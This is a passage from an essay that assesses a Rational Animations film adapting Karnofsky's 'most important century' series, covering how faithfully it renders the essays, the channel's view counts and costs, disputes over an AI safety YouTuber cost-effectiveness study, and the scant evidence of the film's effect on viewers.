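The film is also more cheerful than the essay about expansion. Karnofsky warns near the start of his essay that expansion would not necessarily be good, especially if it stopped other life from emerging, and says he isn't advocating excitement. Miles tells viewers that the future could be full of horrors, but in the closing speech he says that most planets may be dead and "we might fill them with value".

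The film also puts the essay's timeline just before Miles's claims about this century, and viewers could easily take it as evidence for them. Karnofsky uses the timeline only to argue that we live in a special *era*. He points out that even if expansion is 100,000 years away, the present would still look like the very beginning on a chart covering billions of years. He argues for a special *century* separately, from economic growth and AI.

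On economic growth, the script is about as cautious as the essays. Miles tells viewers that scepticism is sensible and that business as usual might continue for the foreseeable future. The chapter on biological anchors is more one-sided. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls the method the best available but trusts it less than climate models, which many experts have worked on for decades. He considers reasons why its dates might be too early as well as too late. They might be too early, for instance, because a company that could afford the computing power might still not find a practical way to let an AI system attempt scientific research millions of times. Barnett mentions the large uncertainty and explains why the dates might be too late, but gives no specific reason why they might be too early. Karnofsky did lean towards thinking them too late, so the script conveys his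 opinion more faithfully than the debate.

### What viewers found missing

The forum commenter who was unconvinced about deep learning also complained that the film glossed over physical limits, government reactions and the practical conclusions. The essays answer some of these complaints.

Karnofsky calculates that at 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each one would have to support several economies as large as today's. If output doubled every year, it would reach similar limits within about 250 years. *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who argued that creativity could go on making life better without using more material. Barnett reduces all this to a remark that physical limits rule out an infinite economy. Karnofsky's essays say much less about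 limits that might apply within decades. A commenter on the burden-of-proof essay argued that many existing technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient. Karnofsky replied that this would have to be shown for the specific bottlenecks that might prevent something like digital people.

The essays cover governments only somewhat better than the film does. Karnofsky discusses the rights that digital people would need and how a dictator could abuse control of their world. Cotra describes the pessimists' fear that companies and countries would deploy dangerous systems to avoid falling behind. But neither works out whether governments would slow AI down before it transformed the economy, the reaction that matters most to the film's argument. Karnofsky later wrote separately about how major governments could help.

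The film's practical advice amounts to vigilance, which is close to Karnofsky's position, but Barnett leaves out the reasoning. In his overview on Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains that many actions might make things better or worse, and that it is hard to tell which. He therefore asks readers to take whatever steps are clearly good and prepare to do more later, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. Miles ends by warning that there "might be only so much time left", which encourages urgency without Karnofsky's hesitation.

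The commenter also asked whether anyone would act differently if this were only the seventeenth most important century. Barnett replied that the ranking affects when to give, because if this century matters most, donors should spend their money now instead of investing it for later. The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that there are no "older humanities" to learn from and that nobody can know how much money a later century will need. The film doesn't give a concrete answer like Barnett's.

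## How many people has the video reached, and with what effect?

A search found no dated view count for the film. In the undated appeal for board members, Ascani gave the channel's totals as 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. Two companies that sell analytics to YouTube creators provide dated figures for the channel. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) gives 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views for 21 April 2025, and OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* gives 470,000 and 34.2 million for 17 August 2026. Ascani presumably wrote the appeal between those dates.

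It is hard to learn anything about the film from these totals. The channel's most-viewed upload, a clip called "epic conway's game of life", has about 5.5 million views, or 16% of the channel's total. (The Game of Life is a simple set of rules that makes patterns move around a grid.) The clip may well be older than Rational Animations, since the YouTube account dates from September 2011. OutlierKit also attributes 27% of the views to Shorts, YouTube's format for very short videos, although the same AI-generated page puts the channel's short-form content at 0%.

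The channel's average isn't a reliable basis for estimating this video's views. OutlierKit's figures imply a median of roughly 240,000 views for recent uploads, but one of those reached 659,000. This video is from 2022 and is nearly three times as long as the channel's usual videos, so its count could be well above or below the median.

### What the channel's audience cost

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to work out how much viewing each channel produced for its money. Both were involved with Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including videos about AI safety. They measured output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

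views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

*Qa* is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence or more relevant skills count for more. *Qf* is the fidelity of the message, or how well a minute of the video conveys something important compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches the one the scorer most wants viewers to hear. Abramovitch divided the result by each channel's costs, counting unpaid work at its market rate and subtracting revenue. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

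Rational Animations came eighth. Abramovitch first estimated its funding at about $3.5 million, counting $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and adding about 10% for smaller donors. The channel then told Abramovitch that it had received and spent $4,395,132. The 2021 grants account for $315,000 of this.

Ascani, posting as Writer, told one forum user that scripts cost far less than animation and would continue to as the team grew. By April 2025 the channel described itself as a team of about 40. Ascani also hoped to eventually hire a fact-checker. A fact-checker might have caught the film's mix-up over the survey of AI researchers.

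In the study's Effective Altruism Forum post, Abramovitch said that Rational Animations ranked low mainly because "they spend a boatload of money", more than all the other channels combined. The channel also ranked eighth before any adjustment for quality. Michael Dickens, a commenter, ranked ten of the channels by views per dollar instead, and Rational Animations came ninth, with about five.

All of these figures are for the whole channel, so the study can't be used to work out what the 2022 film cost or how many people it reached per dollar. Abramovitch's program collected the views of every video on a channel, so it presumably counted the Game of Life clip. If no grant paid for that clip, counting it would make Rational Animations look more cost-effective than it was.

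### Arguments about the weights

Abramovitch gave Rational Animations an audience weight of 4 and Robert Miles's own channel a weight of 12. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and had scored badly in the study, thought the gap was too large. He argued that people think of Miles first because Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and shows his face on screen.

Abramovitch had based the weight partly on asking roughly fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the fifty at two social spots in San Francisco, and conceded that this could bias the answers. I think Trazzi has the stronger argument. A survey of people who already move in AI safety circles will pick up the successes of the oldest channel, and it can't show what the average viewer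 of either channel is like. Still, Rational Animations ranked just as low without the weight.

Some of the study's other inputs were badly off. Miles replied that the study put his costs at $1 million, though he had received about $300,000 in grants, and that it left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen answered that the $1 million was probably meant to include the pay Miles had given up. Chen had more confidence in the ranking than in the value of any single viewer-minute, but errors this large could change the ranking too.

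### How much of the film do people watch?

Abramovitch assumed that the average view of a Rational Animations video lasted 33% of its length, a figure based on conversations with creators. Trazzi called this far too optimistic for podcasts, since his own most-viewed episodes averaged 12%. A good twelve-minute video of his reached about 40%. Dickens guessed that 33% was about right for long videos and too low for short ones. The creator of AI Species, another channel in the study, reported 30–35%.

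None of these figures comes from a half-hour animated film. Trazzi's 12% is for long interviews, which are a poor comparison. But Rational Animations' recent videos average just under twelve minutes, and people tend to watch a smaller share of longer videos, so the share watched of this film could easily be below the channel's average.

The table is only an illustration of how much the choice matters. It assumes the video is 32 minutes long, because Rational Animations' credits mention an animation at 31:50.

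| Assumed share watched | Minutes watched per 100,000 views | Average minutes per view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 1,056,000 | 10.6 |
| 12% | 384,000 | 3.8 |

Someone who watched for 3.8 minutes would still be in the opening chapter about history, and someone who watched for 10.6 minutes would have just reached the duplicator. Neither would have heard the main argument, because the film doesn't turn to AI as the likely cause of explosive growth until 14:55. But few people stop exactly at the average. If everyone either left at once or watched to the end, an average of 3.8 minutes would mean 12,000 complete viewings per 100,000 views, and an average of 10.6 minutes would mean 33,000.

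Dickens also objected to treating every minute as equally valuable, because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Another commenter made a similar point, that people say the most important things first. This film leaves them until the end, so a viewer who stops after five minutes has learned that the world changed a lot after 1500, which most people already knew.

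### Did it change anyone's mind?

The direct evidence of the video's effect is a handful of comments. One reader of the script on the Effective Altruism Forum loved the animation and wrote that without the video they would have read Karnofsky's series months later or not at all. They had put it off because they expected it to be unconvincing, and they were just as unconvinced after the video. This was the commenter who already expected transformative AI this century, so the video had little left to persuade them of. It did lead them to write some of the most useful criticism of the argument.

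Another viewer found the film too long and digressive. About halfway through, they had to take a break and had lost track of the original point and how it led to the current one. They suggested making at least three shorter videos, each with its own hook and ending. The chapter "When Will Advanced AI Arrive?" begins almost exactly halfway through, just after the brief chapter that connects AI to economic growth. A viewer who stopped paying attention for a minute during that brief chapter could miss the reason for the rest of the film. Splitting the film seems right to me, since the chapters on growth and on Cotra's report could each stand alone.

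The sound also drew a complaint. Ascani asked for details of what was wrong with Miles's audio, having thought it better than usual.

The testimony for the essays is stronger. A reader who reviewed the series on LessWrong had thought that advanced AI was a long way off and would have only moderate effects. The essays basically persuaded them that it would probably transform the world within a few decades, and were part of the reason they decided to become an alignment researcher. They had found the series through Karnofsky's interview on Ezra Klein's podcast.

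This evidence doesn't show that the essays work better than the film, because people who finish four hours of essays are more interested to begin with than people who click on a cartoon, and readers who changed careers are more likely to write a review. The podcast brought Karnofsky's argument to this reader's attention, much as the film did for the forum commenter. Abramovitch thinks that major career changes often take one to three years of contact with effective altruist ideas. If so, a half-hour film could contribute to many of them without anyone naming it as the cause.

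A video by the much larger channel Kurzgesagt gives some idea of how many viewers might click through to Karnofsky's essays. Open Philanthropy sponsored that video, which was also about humanity's long-run future. When it had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to an article by 80,000 Hours, or about 0.07% of views, and 85 of them had subscribed to the newsletter. At that rate, 100,000 views of the Rational Animations film would send about 75 people to the essays. The true number could be quite different, because the film adapted the essays it linked to.

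A survey would be better evidence than clicks or comments. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, said in the discussion of Abramovitch's study that his group surveys people on whether an article or video changed their minds about AI as an existential risk. The group reports that an average of 22% were persuaded and stayed persuaded. A similar survey about this film could also ask whether viewers remembered why AI might speed up growth.

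### What its makers thought

When someone on LessWrong asked which of the channel's videos to start with, Ascani named this film as one of two favourite explainers. The other was about why humanity might have appeared unusually early in the history of the universe. Ascani also listed three favourites for animation, and this film was not among them. In the comment, Ascani mentions a meeting at Manifest, a forecasting conference first held in September 2023, so the comment dates from then or later.

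But in an undated post in *Writer's Shortform*, written after the film came out, Ascani described a stronger desire to discuss the central disagreements about AI alignment, prompted by an article by Karnofsky and a tweet by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Ascani said the channel would make fewer videos like the one on the most important century and go "straight to AI notkilleveryonism", a joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. It is unclear whether Ascani wrote this before or after the list of favourites. The two remarks are compatible, since Ascani could think the film a good explanation and still prefer to spend the next budget on misalignment.

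By April 2025, the channel's YouTube description named AI safety as its particular focus. The channel still covers other subjects, and its biggest recent success on OutlierKit's list, "Do they know that we know that they know?", is about common knowledge.

In *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, the channel also asked viewers to take action. It worked on the video with ControlAI, a campaign group that has a tool for emailing politicians about the risks of AI. When someone criticised the video's ending, Writer agreed that general advice would probably have aged better than an appeal tied to one organisation.

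Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, compared the results with those of Siliconversations, a much smaller channel. A Siliconversations video about emailing representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. The Rational Animations video had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, based on conversations with people at ControlAI and Rational Animations, that it led to far fewer emails. If so, it produced fewer than one email per 700 views.

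Trazzi's explanation is that the smaller channel's entire video was about sending the email. He therefore wants to judge videos by how often viewers act rather than by minutes watched. The 2022 film would do badly on that test, because it asks viewers only to be vigilant. Trazzi admits that the test is short-sighted for videos that introduce people to a subject, since some of those people may do something useful years later.
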